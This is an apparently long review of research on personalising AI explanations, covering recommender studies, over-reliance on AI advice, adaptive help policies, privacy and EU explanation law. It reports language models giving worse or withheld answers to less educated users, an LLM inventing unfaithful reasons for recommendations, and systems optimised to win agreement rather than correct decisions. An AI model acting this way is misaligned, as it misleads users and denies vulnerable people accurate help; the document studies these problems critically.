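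The researchers tested all 70 pairings of ten personality ratings with the seven kinds of reason, and corrected for the number of tests. Calm people were somewhat more receptive to popularity as a reason, and anxious people were somewhat more receptive to similar artists. But the perceived accuracy of the recommendation had about twice as large an effect as anything to do with personality.

Most of the differences did not call for tailoring. People who were used to charts liked one of the diagrams, a Venn diagram, more than others did, but there was no sign that they preferred it to text. People who were more open to new experiences wanted more reasons, and people who described themselves as dependable wanted fewer. Kouki and colleagues considered these effects too small to matter much and suggested giving everyone three or four reasons. (Almost 40% of participants selected no reasons at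 all when asked to rank them, although this may have been a quirk of the design.)

The study can't show whether any of these reasons helped people choose music. Participants already knew most of the artists, rating their novelty at only 2.1 out of 7 on average, and even a persuasive reason to try a band is of no use to someone who is already a fan.

The music trial mentioned earlier, in which explanations gave people with a low need for cognition more confidence, has a similar problem. According to Conati and colleagues, 71 people each made one playlist with explanations and one without, and performance was measured by how confident they felt in each. Interviews suggested that explanations made people with a low need for cognition think more about the songs, which could lead to better playlists. But confidence in a playlist doesn't show that it is good, and a better test might be whether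 people still enjoyed it a week later.

Millecamp and colleagues followed this up in *Knowing me, knowing you* (2022), a trial that adapted explanations to listeners' need for cognition, musical sophistication and openness. They aimed to find designs that fitted different listeners' preferences, but a design can do that without helping anyone find better music. A real system would also have to identify each listener's traits. Conati and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to detect need for cognition from eye movements reached 67% accuracy only after the system had processed most of the session.

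### Explanations that mention films people have seen

Language models can now write much more detailed explanations than a genre and an actor's name. *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) tested such explanations on 759 people in the United States. Participants marked which of ten films they had seen. GPT-4 Turbo then gave them recommendations with no explanation, a generic explanation or one that referred to films they had seen. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

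| | No explanation | Generic | Based on films seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scope for feedback | 4.87 | 4.90 | 5.22 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 4.97 | 4.92 | 5.02 |
| Usefulness for deciding | 5.24 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Willingness to watch | 4.53 | 4.31 | 4.70 |

Tailored explanations made people 0.39 points more willing to watch a film than generic ones did, but only 0.17 points more willing than no explanation did. More than half of the 0.39-point difference arose because generic explanations made people less willing to watch. In a regression that accounted for each person rating several films, the gain from tailored explanations over no explanation was 0.24 points (standard error 0.124), which is borderline significant. People did not find tailored explanations more useful for deciding than generic ones.

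The two kinds of explanation also differed in ways unrelated to the reader. The generic text for *Interstellar* described it as "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", while the tailored text compared it with *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Some people may have disliked the burrito simile itself. A trial in which some people read comparisons with films that somebody else had seen would separate the effect of the writing from the effect of matching the films to the reader.

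In Feng and colleagues' study, people who already found recommender systems helpful gave higher ratings overall. Feng and colleagues say these people gained the most from explanations, but they did not test whether the difference between explanations was larger for this group. Their analysis therefore gives no reason to reserve tailored explanations for enthusiasts.

A smaller experiment with 140 people, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also found that explanations based on films people had seen made them more willing to watch the recommended ones. No one in either experiment then watched the recommended films, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that watching them might change people's views. Both language models are also much less capable than current ones, which could probably write better explanations of either kind.

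### Familiar reasons and faithful ones

An explanation based on films someone has seen may also be untrue. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) tested this with 326 students and staff at a Belgian university. Their recommender treats each person as a mixture of five typical viewers and predicts a rating by taking a weighted average of what those viewers would give the film. In an invented example, a person is 70% one typical viewer, who would give a film 5, and 30% another, who would give it 3, so the predicted rating is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4.

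A language model then wrote explanations of one or two sentences. It based them on this calculation for one group, on films each person had rated highly for a second, and on both for a third. A fourth group received no explanations.

People whose explanations mentioned their past favourites agreed more strongly that they understood why the system had recommended the film and how the system worked in general. But the system does not pick films by comparing them with past favourites. Someone's earlier ratings do help to determine their mixture of viewers, but the language model added the comparisons. One explanation described *Iron Man* as much like *Gone Girl*, a link that had no part in the calculation. A reader who found this convincing would feel better informed about the system but have a less accurate idea of it.

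The faithful explanations were at a disadvantage because the researchers told the language model to describe broad trends without mentioning the method or the weights. Several people complained that these explanations were vague enough to fit any film. An explanation such as "People with tastes like yours tend to rate this film highly" might have been both true and clear. The differences between the groups were also small or negligible, so the results are weak evidence that people generally prefer unfaithful explanations.

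People were less satisfied with explanations that combined both sources than with either of the other two kinds, and found them less helpful for making an informed decision. Some could not see how the films mentioned related to the recommendation. Opinions of the recommended films hardly differed between the four groups, including the group with no explanation (p = 0.64). All three kinds of explanation were tailored to the user, so the study can't show whether tailoring works better than a good generic explanation.

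### Persuading people and helping them choose

Willingness to watch a film is weak evidence of a good choice, because an explanation can raise it for bad films as easily as for good ones. Suppose a service recommends 100 films to someone who would enjoy 60 of them. (These figures are invented.)

| | Watched | Enjoyed | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Persuasive explanation | 70 | 42 | 28 |
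| Informative explanation | 50 | 42 | 8 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of films watched by 40%, but the share the person enjoys stays at 60%. The informative explanation leads to as many enjoyable films as the persuasive one and 20 fewer bad ones. Measuring only willingness to watch would make the persuasive explanation look better and the informative one look ineffective. Likewise, readers in Munduku and Negre's sentence-order experiment may have benefited from better understanding even though acceptance did not change.

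Satisfaction ratings have a different weakness. People usually give them before they know how their choice will turn out, so they can judge only whether the explanation was pleasant to read and seemed relevant. An explanation that mentions a favourite actor does well on both counts. Asking again afterwards helps only if people remember what they are rating. In the experiments that used Amazon reviews, some participants confused the reviews with the explanations, so Tintarev and Masthoff had to discard the later ratings of the explanations.

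Satisfaction still matters to some extent, because an explanation can't help people who won't read it. More than half of the readers given the bare explanations left before anyone could measure accuracy. But once people are willing to read an explanation, making it more likeable may not make it more useful. A streaming service could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning generic and tailored explanations and asking people to rate each film after watching it.

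## Do tailored explanations help people follow a model only when it is right?

Few experiments on tailored explanations have measured separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. Several of those that did gave the system information about whether the model was wrong, which a real system would not have.

### Why reasons can make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation helps people reject wrong advice only if it looks different when the advice is wrong and the reader notices. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give an example of wrong advice whose explanation looks much like one for good advice. A fictional client wants to become more flexible. Yoga and pilates would suit him, but the program recommends running and rope skipping, because running lets him exercise at the highest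 intensity he can manage. The reason is true but irrelevant to flexibility. Someone who reads it quickly may take the sensible-sounding reason as a sign that the program is competent. Buçinca and colleagues attribute much over-reliance to such shallow reading.

An explanation can raise people's accuracy simply by making them agree more often with a fairly good model, even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. In an invented example, a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation raises agreement with all its advice from 70% to 80%. People now follow 64 right recommendations instead of 56, and 16 wrong ones instead of 14, so their right decisions rise from 62 to 68. If the model were right in only 50 cases, the same increase in agreement would leave their accuracy at 50%. Tailoring could add to this problem, as in the earlier example where it raised both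 trust and over-reliance.

### Balancing what people like and what works

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, ran two experiments in which people directed a self-driving car through a simulated city. The car did the driving, and the person chose the direction at each junction. A navigation program suggested a direction and gave a reason. About 30% of the time it suggested the opposite of the best direction. The reason took one of three forms:

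- A *sentence* might say that roadworks blocked the road to the right.
- A *highlighted picture* marked the parts of the view that mattered to the suggestion.
- A *decision tree* was a flowchart of true-or-false checks, with the path to the suggestion highlighted.

The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and made the bad ones refer to something irrelevant, such as the weather or the radio. They told participants beforehand that a reason like this meant the program was malfunctioning and that they should do the opposite of what it recommended.

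In the first experiment, 30 people made three trips with each form. They preferred sentences to pictures and pictures to trees, and they followed wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with pictures. Trees took longest to read, but people made the fewest back-to-back mistakes with them. People who preferred a particular form did not do best with it, so a system that followed their preferences could have made their driving worse.

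Silva and colleagues then built a system that keeps two records for each user: which forms the user wants to see again, and which forms come before wrong turns. From the first record it calculates a penalty for each form:

negative responses × total responses / positive responses.

It divides each penalty by the number of forms that have had at least one negative response, then uses a standard function called softmax to turn the results into probabilities, with larger penalties giving smaller probabilities. Suppose someone has seen each form 10 times and disliked sentences twice, pictures five times and trees four times. The penalties are 2.5, 10 and 6.7, and the system would choose sentences 75% of the time, pictures 6% and trees 19%. The same calculation with wrong turns in place of dislikes gives a second set of probabilities. The system mixes the two:

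*λ* × preference probability + (1 − *λ*) × performance probability.

*λ* comes from a neural network that predicts which direction the user will choose. If the network gives a 90% chance to the best direction, *λ* is 0.9 and preferences dominate; if it gives a 90% chance to a wrong one, *λ* is 0.1 and performance dominates. Users therefore mostly get the form they like when a mistake is unlikely, and the form that has worked for them when a mistake is likely.

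In the second experiment, 60 people each made three trips with this balanced version and three with one alternative.

| Alternative | People | Wrong advice followed | Extra steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 12 | Less with the balanced version (p = 0.018) | Fewer with the balanced version (p = 0.038) |
| Random form each time | 12 | Less with the balanced version (p = 0.033) | No significant difference (p = 0.15) |
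| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference (p = 0.15) | No significant difference (p = 0.31) |
| Sentences for everyone | 12 | No significant difference (p = 0.87) | No significant difference (p = 0.38) |

People gave the preference-only version more favourable feedback during the trips, but they followed more wrong advice with it. Similarly, in the camera experiment described earlier, people gave higher ratings to explanations that left them with a less accurate impression.

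The last row is the most relevant to tailoring because it compares the balanced version with the best generic explanation, which it did not beat. Silva and colleagues conclude that their method will do no worse than the best single form in a new setting, but 12 people are far too few to establish that. The method could still be useful where nobody yet knows which form is best.

The system also had to know the best direction at every junction to count mistakes and set *λ*. A navigation program that knew this could recommend the best direction every time. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that such information may be hard to get outside a simulator. Real explanations of wrong advice also seldom include an agreed warning sign. Even with such a sign, some participants who recognised a bad suggestion followed it anyway, because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped it would be right this time.

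### Learning from each decision

The system in the driving experiment chose only the form of the explanation. A more general method can choose any explanation, or none, by treating each decision as a small experiment on the user. Computer scientists call this a *contextual bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machines whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing. It works as follows:

1. A case arrives. The system has information about the case, the model's confidence and the user's earlier decisions.
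2. The system estimates the reward it would get from each possible explanation and from showing none.
3. It picks one, shows it and observes what the user decides.
4. It calculates the actual reward and updates its estimates for that user.

The simplest reward is 1 for a right final decision and 0 for a wrong one. A system that always picked the explanation with the best record so far might never return to a better one that had failed once or twice by bad luck, but if it kept trying everything, users would see many poor explanations. One solution is to add a bonus for uncertainty to each explanation's score, such as 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of times the user has seen that explanation.

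For example, suppose a doctor made the right decision in 70% of 20 cases with a chart and 60% of five cases with a rule. The chart scores 0.70 + 0.11 = 0.81 and the rule scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, so the system tries the rule again. If the rule's average is still 60% after ten cases, its score falls to 0.76 and the system goes back to the chart.

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tested this approach on Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players compete to answer first as a question is revealed one word at a time, with clues that run from obscure to easy. A program always displayed its best guess, and a selector decided at the start of each question which explanations to add. It could show the program's other leading guesses, similar past questions, highlighted words, or a colour that signalled whether to answer now or wait. The selector had 20 combinations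 to choose from, including no explanation.

The reward estimated how likely an answer was to beat an opponent. A right answer halfway through the question earned 0.3, and one at the end only 0.05. The selector used LinUCB, an algorithm that also adds a bonus for uncertainty but bases its estimates on features of the question, the program's guesses and the player's record. The selector can therefore apply what it learns from one question to similar ones.

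Twenty online workers answered 60 questions each, and 20 trivia enthusiasts played a tournament of 144 questions. In both experiments, players with selected explanations scored higher on average than players with all the explanations, a random selection or only the colour signal. Enthusiasts with selected explanations also beat the program playing alone, so they must have departed from its advice at some of the right moments. Online workers with selected explanations only roughly matched the program, and did only slightly better than those who saw every explanation.

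These comparisons are shaky because each version had only about four or five players. The reward also combines speed with accuracy, so the scores don't show how often players followed wrong guesses. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from fitting explanations to individuals. After about 60 questions, the selector favoured highlights, then similar questions, then other guesses, the same order of usefulness the researchers had found in an earlier study. If most players benefit from the same explanations, one selector trained on everybody might do as well as a personal one. Giving some players a selector trained on somebody else would test this.

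The learning was also slow. The enthusiasts' selector needed about as many questions before its ranking stabilized as the online workers answered in total. A film service could gather that many decisions from a regular user, but a doctor might see a serious alert only a few times a week.

### When the reward is agreement

The system can't calculate the reward for a right decision until the right answer is known. That takes seconds in a quiz but may take a day on a hospital ward, where a doctor who acts on an alert may also prevent the deterioration that would have shown the alert was right. Designers may therefore be tempted to reward agreement with the model, which they can observe immediately.

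Judging explanations by how often users agree with the model can favour the worse explanation. Suppose 80 of 100 alerts are correct. With one explanation, a doctor accepts 78 of the correct alerts and 17 of the 20 false ones. With another, the doctor accepts 78 of the correct alerts but only four of the false ones. The doctor agrees with the model more often with the first explanation (95 times, against 82) but makes fewer correct decisions (81, against 94).

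*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) used agreement with the model as the target and still got good results. Its system, Ardent, learns which of five kinds of explanation tend to persuade a person to accept the model's answer, and shows those first. For each kind, it draws a random value from the plausible range of how persuasive that kind is and acts as if the value were true, so it tries uncertain explanations more often.

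In an experiment with Ardent, 32 people identified 70 small, blurry pictures of things such as trucks. People were right 72.5% of the time before seeing the model's answer, and the model was right half the time. Final accuracy was 83.4% with Ardent, 76.1% when the explanations came in random order, and 75.7% when people saw only the kind they had picked as their favourite at the start.

Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%, so people must have rejected many wrong ones. They could see from the picture when an explanation made no sense. A doctor can't check a risk score so easily, and in that setting a system that learns to win agreement might learn only to persuade. The experiment also had no group in which everyone saw the five kinds of explanation in the same sensible order, so it can't show that a personal order was necessary.

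### Changing the amount of help

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to withhold advice from people who accept it too easily. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tested this with logic puzzles in which participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many imaginary aliens as they could. The program's recommendation was the best one 60% of the time, acceptable but not the best 20% of the time, and wrong the remaining 20%. It could appear with a short explanation before the participant answered, appear afterwards, or not appear at all.

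The researchers identified over-reliers by inserting *probe questions*, for which the program deliberately gave a wrong answer. In the first experiment, with 147 people, two probes were enough to tell over-reliers from other participants with 92% accuracy. Adding response times and personality scores did not improve the accuracy. The 92% figure may be too high, because the researchers defined over-reliers by their behaviour over the first half of the session, which seems to have included the probes.

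They then designed a policy for each group from earlier data. Over-reliers saw recommendations before answering when the program was certain and saw none when it was uncertain. Other people nearly always saw recommendations before answering, but on easy questions when the program was certain, they had to answer first. In the second experiment, 526 people received their own group's policy, the other group's policy, recommendations before answering every time, or a random mixture. The table groups the results by the policy people received and shows accuracy in percentage points above or below the program's.

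| Policy | Over-reliers: accuracy | Over-reliers: seconds per question | Others: accuracy | Others: seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for over-reliers | +3 | 32.5 | +8 | 39.8 |
| Designed for others | −3 | 37.5 | +5 | 50.6 |
| Recommendation always first | −3 | 31.0 | +9 | 43.5 |
| Random mixture | −10 | 39.1 | +9 | 48.6 |

Over-reliers were significantly more accurate with the policy designed for them than with any other. The other group's accuracy did not differ significantly between policies. Across all participants, matching people to policies brought no significant gain.

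The table also suggests that matching was unnecessary. The other participants did at least as well with the over-reliers' policy as with their own, and answered about 11 seconds faster. Giving everyone the over-reliers' policy would have produced better average results than matching, without the need for probes. In the terms used earlier, over-reliance was a moderator, but there was no crossover.

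That policy succeeded because the researchers counted the program as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the policy hid every wrong recommendation. The experiment shows that hiding bad advice helps people who would have accepted it, but not that anyone became better at recognising it. Real models are sometimes confident when they are wrong, and over-reliers would presumably still accept those recommendations.

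Matching even seems to have made some careful people less careful. Among people who did not over-rely on the probes, those given the policy designed for them later accepted 41% of wrong recommendations, compared with 18% for those given the random mixture. Swaroop and colleagues infer that people given the random mixture learned to check the program's answers, while among those given their own policy, some checked the answers, some ignored them and some accepted them too readily. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a user's early experience with a system can change the behaviour that the system is trying to adapt to.

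### Learning a policy from past users

Buçinca and colleagues used the exercise task described above to learn which kind of help to give and when. The program could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. They first gave 142 people these options more or less at random. They then learned a fixed policy from the resulting decisions. An advantage of a fixed policy is that people can inspect it before it is used.

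The policy depends on five things: the user's need for cognition, their score on three opening questions, their record so far on the kind of problem at hand, the kind of problem, and whether the program's recommendation is right. These make 64 possible situations. For each kind of help in each situation, the method (called Q-learning) repeatedly updates an estimated value:

new value = old value + *α* × (reward + *γ* × best value in the next situation − old value).

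Here *α* sets how far each new observation moves the estimate, and *γ* sets how much future rewards count. To improve immediate accuracy, the researchers set *γ* to zero and rewarded each right decision. The value is then roughly the average accuracy of earlier people who got that help in that situation. To improve learning, they set *γ* to 0.99 and rewarded right answers given without help on later questions.

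With 24 decisions per person and 256 combinations of situation and help, each combination had only about 13 decisions on average, so many of the estimates must have been rough. But in both of two new experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who received the accuracy policy made significantly more correct decisions than people who always got a recommendation with an explanation, and more than those with any other kind of support the researchers tested. The learning policy was less successful, beating the accuracy policy only in the first experiment and only among people with a low need for cognition.

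In a 2026 article on the research, Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, reports that in many cases people and the program together did better than either alone. This is good evidence that varying the help can improve decisions, but weaker evidence for tailoring it to the user, because the policy also used information about whether a recommendation was right. A policy that used only that information, and nothing about the person, might have achieved most of the gain. The explanations were worded the same for everyone, so the policy mainly tailored the amount of help, although the choice between an explanation alone and one with a recommendation does affect what the reader has to work out.

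Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, also tailor the help rather than the explanation. Their tool, Modiste, uses a contextual bandit to learn whether to give each person support such as a language model's prediction or the consensus of experts. They identify patterns of expertise for which a personal policy should beat one policy for the whole population. For example, someone who is good at biology and bad at history could benefit from getting help only on history questions, while someone who needs help with everything has little use for a personal policy.

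### Reasons for and against

A trial presented in March 2026 comes closer to tailoring the explanation itself. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave a simulated assistant to laypeople answering science questions and to doctors diagnosing patients from their symptoms. People's trust in the assistant at the start of an interaction strongly predicted whether they relied on its advice. The researchers therefore had the assistant give reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance and made decisions more accurate. Making people pause before they answered also reduced over-reliance, but it changed the timing rather than the explanation.

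Matching explanations to users' trust addresses the problem that an explanation can raise agreement with right and wrong advice alike. People who agree too readily see a reason against the advice, which lowers their agreement, and people who dismiss too much see a reason for it, which raises theirs. This would suit the trusting dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who followed the system more whether it was right or wrong. The method requires a measure of trust, but it doesn't require identifying which answers are wrong. However, if trust is high because the model has been right all day, reasons against its advice could make people reject good recommendations.

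### Traits or behaviour?

The evidence for improving appropriate reliance is stronger for tailoring to observed behaviour than to background traits. Swaroop and colleagues made the most direct comparison. In their first experiment, over-reliers had a lower need for cognition and were less open to new experiences. In the second, which had more than three times as many participants, neither difference was significant, but over-reliers were more agreeable, less neurotic and less willing to consider opposing views. Tailoring based on the first experiment would therefore have used the wrong traits for people in the second. Two probe questions measured over-reliance directly, without relying on these traits.

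People's stated preferences were also a poor guide. In the picture experiment, accuracy was nearly eight points higher with the order that Chan and colleagues' system learned from participants' decisions than with participants' stated favourites. In the driving experiment, people accepted more wrong advice when the tailoring followed only their preferences than when it also took their mistakes into account.

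Need for cognition may still help decide how to offer an explanation. Buçinca and colleagues found that people with a high need for cognition were more than twice as likely as others to press the button for help. This fits the tutoring experiments, in which students with a low need for cognition spent less time on explanations. But a system can record whether someone presses the button without using a questionnaire, and that record can change from one day to the next.

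The stronger evidence on behaviour is mostly about whom to help and when. It gives less support for giving different people different explanations, since the driving experiment found no difference in the most relevant comparison, between tailoring explanations and giving everyone sentences. Behaviour can also be hard to measure at work. A hospital could not safely give doctors wrong advice about real patients to see who accepts it. It could include such advice in training on past cases, although doctors may be more careful in training than at the end of a night shift.

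## What are the risks of tailoring, and can users adjust explanations themselves?

A system that learns from doctors' decisions also records which doctors tend to accept wrong advice. This record might help it choose better explanations, but a hospital manager or a patient's lawyer could also want to see it. Tailoring therefore poses a privacy risk, among others. Some of these risks would be smaller if users adjusted explanations themselves, but only for those who do so.

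### What a profile gives away

Swaroop and colleagues needed just two probe questions to identify most of the people who over-relied on their program. Other systems described earlier would use more personal data, such as heart rate or people's writing. Munduku and Negre's participants were volunteers who wrote their texts for the study, but an employer that wanted the same information might take it from staff emails, and staff might not feel free to refuse.

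Some kinds of tailoring need much less data. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot uses only the question the user has just asked. A hospital could ask each doctor once how much technical detail they want and store only the answer. A system that needs a record of behaviour could keep it on the user's device and delete it after a few weeks, though it would then have less to learn from.

Protecting privacy can also make unfairness harder to detect. To find out whether tailored explanations are worse for an ethnic minority, developers have to know which users belong to it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), a recent amendment to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, allows this in exceptional cases. Developers of any AI system, and organisations that use one, may now process such sensitive data where they strictly need it to detect and correct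 harmful bias. The exception covers checking a system, so it does not allow a bank to write different explanations for different ethnic groups.

### Guesses from age and schooling

Tailoring to something already on file, such as age, avoids most of the extra data collection but leads to more wrong guesses. In Nimmo and colleagues' study, older people understood the system less well on average, so a service might give everyone above the median age a simpler explanation. If the relationship in that study (−0.275) held for the service's users, and both ages and scores were roughly normally distributed, age would correctly place about 59% of people in the better or worse half for understanding. Chance alone would give 50%, and tailoring in the earlier example needed about 67% to beat the best single version.

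The mistakes would also affect the same people every time. A 65-year-old data scientist would get the simple version of every explanation from every service that used the same rule. How much this matters depends on what the guess changes. A reader can see that the text is too large or in the wrong language and fix it, but can't easily see that a reason is missing from the explanation.

Language models may treat people differently without being told to. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) found that every model they tested gave worse answers to at least some users with less education or weaker English. The drop was largest for users with both. Among users from outside the United States, those with more formal education got much better answers. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users.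 Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may learn this behavior when developers train them on people's preferences between answers, because people have similar biases.

These results concern models from 2024 or earlier and may not hold for current ones. Newer models can still change the content of an explanation in response to a profile, as Van den Bulck and colleagues found when their prompts gave an applicant's race.

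Developers can reduce this risk by telling the language model what kind of text to write instead of describing the reader. For example, the instruction "Use short sentences and explain any medical term" changes the wording without mentioning that the reader left school at 16. Developers can also choose the reasons in a separate step before the language model receives any profile, as long as a later check compares the finished text with those reasons. To test the whole system, they can run the same case several times, changing only the profile, and look for reasons that disappear.

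### Reasons people need in order to object

Omitting a reason from an explanation does the most harm when someone wants to contest a decision. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's large debts, short time in their current job, a missed payment and their postcode. A letter tailored to a layperson mentions only the debts and the job, which the applicant can change. But the missed payment belongs to somebody else with a similar name, and the use of the postcode might be evidence of discrimination. The applicant spends a year paying off debts and never learns that they had grounds for a complaint.

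Putting changeable factors first, as XstrAI does for patients, would also poorly serve someone who suspects discrimination, because that person needs to know about characteristics they can't change.

The European consumer organisation BEUC makes the legal version of this argument in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It draws on the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argued that people's other rights often determine what an explanation must contain. For example, people need to see errors to use a right to correct them, and need to see which factors counted to use a right not to suffer discrimination. BEUC therefore wants explanations to cover the system's purpose, the specific personal data it used and how that data led to the outcome. BEUC lobbies for consumers, and its paper doesn't test whether people would understand all this information. A letter listing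 40 inputs could obscure the missed payment as much as a letter listing two.

Tailoring should probably determine what people read first without limiting what they can find out. Every version of the loan letter could link to the same full list of reasons. It could also mention what it leaves out, such as "Two other things counted against you, including a payment recorded as missed in March." The applicant could read that in a few seconds and would know at once that the record was wrong.

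### Explanations that persuade

An organisation may prefer explanations that people accept without argument. In an invented example, a lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and tries out two letters. With a standard letter, 100 people appeal, including 30 of those wrongly refused. With a letter that addresses each applicant's worries, 60 appeal, including 15 of those wrongly refused. If the lender rewards its system for keeping appeals down, the system will select the second letter, and 35 wrong refusals will stand instead of 20. This can happen even if everything in the second letter is true and nobody intends to deceive. Chan and colleagues' Ardent had a similar target, since it learned which explanations won agreement.

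*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is about a related subject, but political persuasion is an imperfect guide to tailoring explanations. A political message argues for a view, while an explanation should report why a model produced its output. Measuring how much more persuasive personalising makes political arguments would therefore not show how much more persuasive it makes an explanation of a risk score.

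The most direct safeguard is for the lender to judge its letters by how many wrongly refused people appeal, using a sample of refusals that staff review by hand. This costs more than counting appeals, and a lender has little commercial reason to pay for it unless a regulator asks.

### What the rules require

*Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in some decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The systems covered are those listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. They include systems used in employment,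 education and access to essential services, but not those that recommend films.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, gives that date for all the remaining provisions that the recent amendment did not postpone. The final text, which the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted in June, does not postpone Article 86. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) had given the same date for Article 86 in a consumer manual written before the amendment.

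The right may have little effect until 2 December 2027. The amendment postponed until then the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before that date. Systems already in use by that date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A court could read these provisions differently.

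Meanwhile, people can use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which takes precedence over Article 86 where both would give a right to an explanation. BEUC describes a case in which an algorithm rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract. The company refused to explain, partly to protect its trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company had to explain how it had reached the result "in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

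None of this requires an explanation tailored to the individual, and one plain letter that most applicants could follow might well be enough. But a letter is hardly meaningful to an applicant who can't understand it, so an organisation might need to provide a simpler version or a translation to meet its duty. A tailored explanation could also fall short of that duty if it left out reasons that the applicant needs for a complaint.

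The US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closer to recommending tailoring. Its report NISTIR 8312 (NIST, 2021) proposes four principles for explainable AI. One, called "meaningful", is that explanations should be "understandable to individual users". The draft by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) adds that different users will require different types of explanation, because no single type suits everyone. These are proposals, not legal duties, and a generic explanation that every user understood would satisfy the "meaningful" principle as worded. Under a separate accuracy principle, an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output, so a familiar reason that played no part in the output would fail, however well the reader understood it.

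### Letting people choose and ask

Users can adjust explanations by setting the level of detail, opening further layers beneath a short summary, or asking questions in a chat. These options don't depend on assumptions about what kind of person the user is. In the loan example, an applicant who wanted every reason could see them all, whatever the letter's author had assumed about them.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this kind of control at Delft University of Technology. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. The model was right about seven of the ten. One group saw no explanations. The other four could choose among five kinds: a SHAP chart, a curve for any one input, a counterfactual, the path through a decision tree, and a tool for changing the applicant's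 details to see what the model would then predict. These groups differed in how they reached the explanations:

- The *dashboard* had a tab for each kind.
- The *button chat* offered set questions to click on.
- The *fitted chat* was the same, but it also commented on the three facts that the participant had called most important before seeing the recommendation.
- The *GPT-4 chat* let people type any question and wrote its own replies around the explanations.

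| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | Fitted chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the model's | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Switched when wrong and the model was right | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their answer when right and the model was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

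Over-reliance rose significantly with all four kinds of access. Without explanations, people who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice more than half the time. With the GPT-4 chat, they did so only 11% of the time, which was also significantly less often than with the dashboard. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because people who followed the model more often also corrected more of their own mistakes. Anyone who had accepted all ten recommendations would have scored 70%, which is above every group's average.

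None of the tests found a significant difference between chat and the dashboard, although the abstract says that chat produced better understanding and higher trust. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other explanation groups on the study's objective measure of understanding, which compared the three facts that participants called most important with the model's SHAP ranking. The measure is weak, since someone could copy the right answer from the SHAP chart without understanding why those facts mattered.

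He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. Participants who rated their understanding and the explanations more highly tended to over-rely more. But people who trusted the model from the start might have given higher ratings, so the correlation doesn't prove that the explanations created an illusion.

The GPT-4 result needs some caution because the researchers apparently added the fifth group later instead of assigning people to all five at once. *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis (Aishwarya, 2023), reports the same experiment with only the first four groups. The result may also differ with current language models, which would explain a SHAP chart better than GPT-4 did. Better explanations might improve understanding, but if fluent replies made wrong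 advice convincing, they could also make over-reliance worse.

The most useful comparison for tailoring is between the two button-operated chats, because only one adapted to the user's own reasons. Trust and reliance did not differ significantly between them. With about 60 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but there was no sign of a large one. Xuan and colleagues' newer chatbot, which tells people what an explanation can't answer, had a narrower aim and more success.

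### People who never ask

The Delft experiment can't show who would use these controls unprompted, because participants had to open at least two kinds of explanation for each applicant. Even so, Aishwarya found that people who used the chats opened fewer explanations as they worked through the ten applicants. They may have learned what they needed or got bored.

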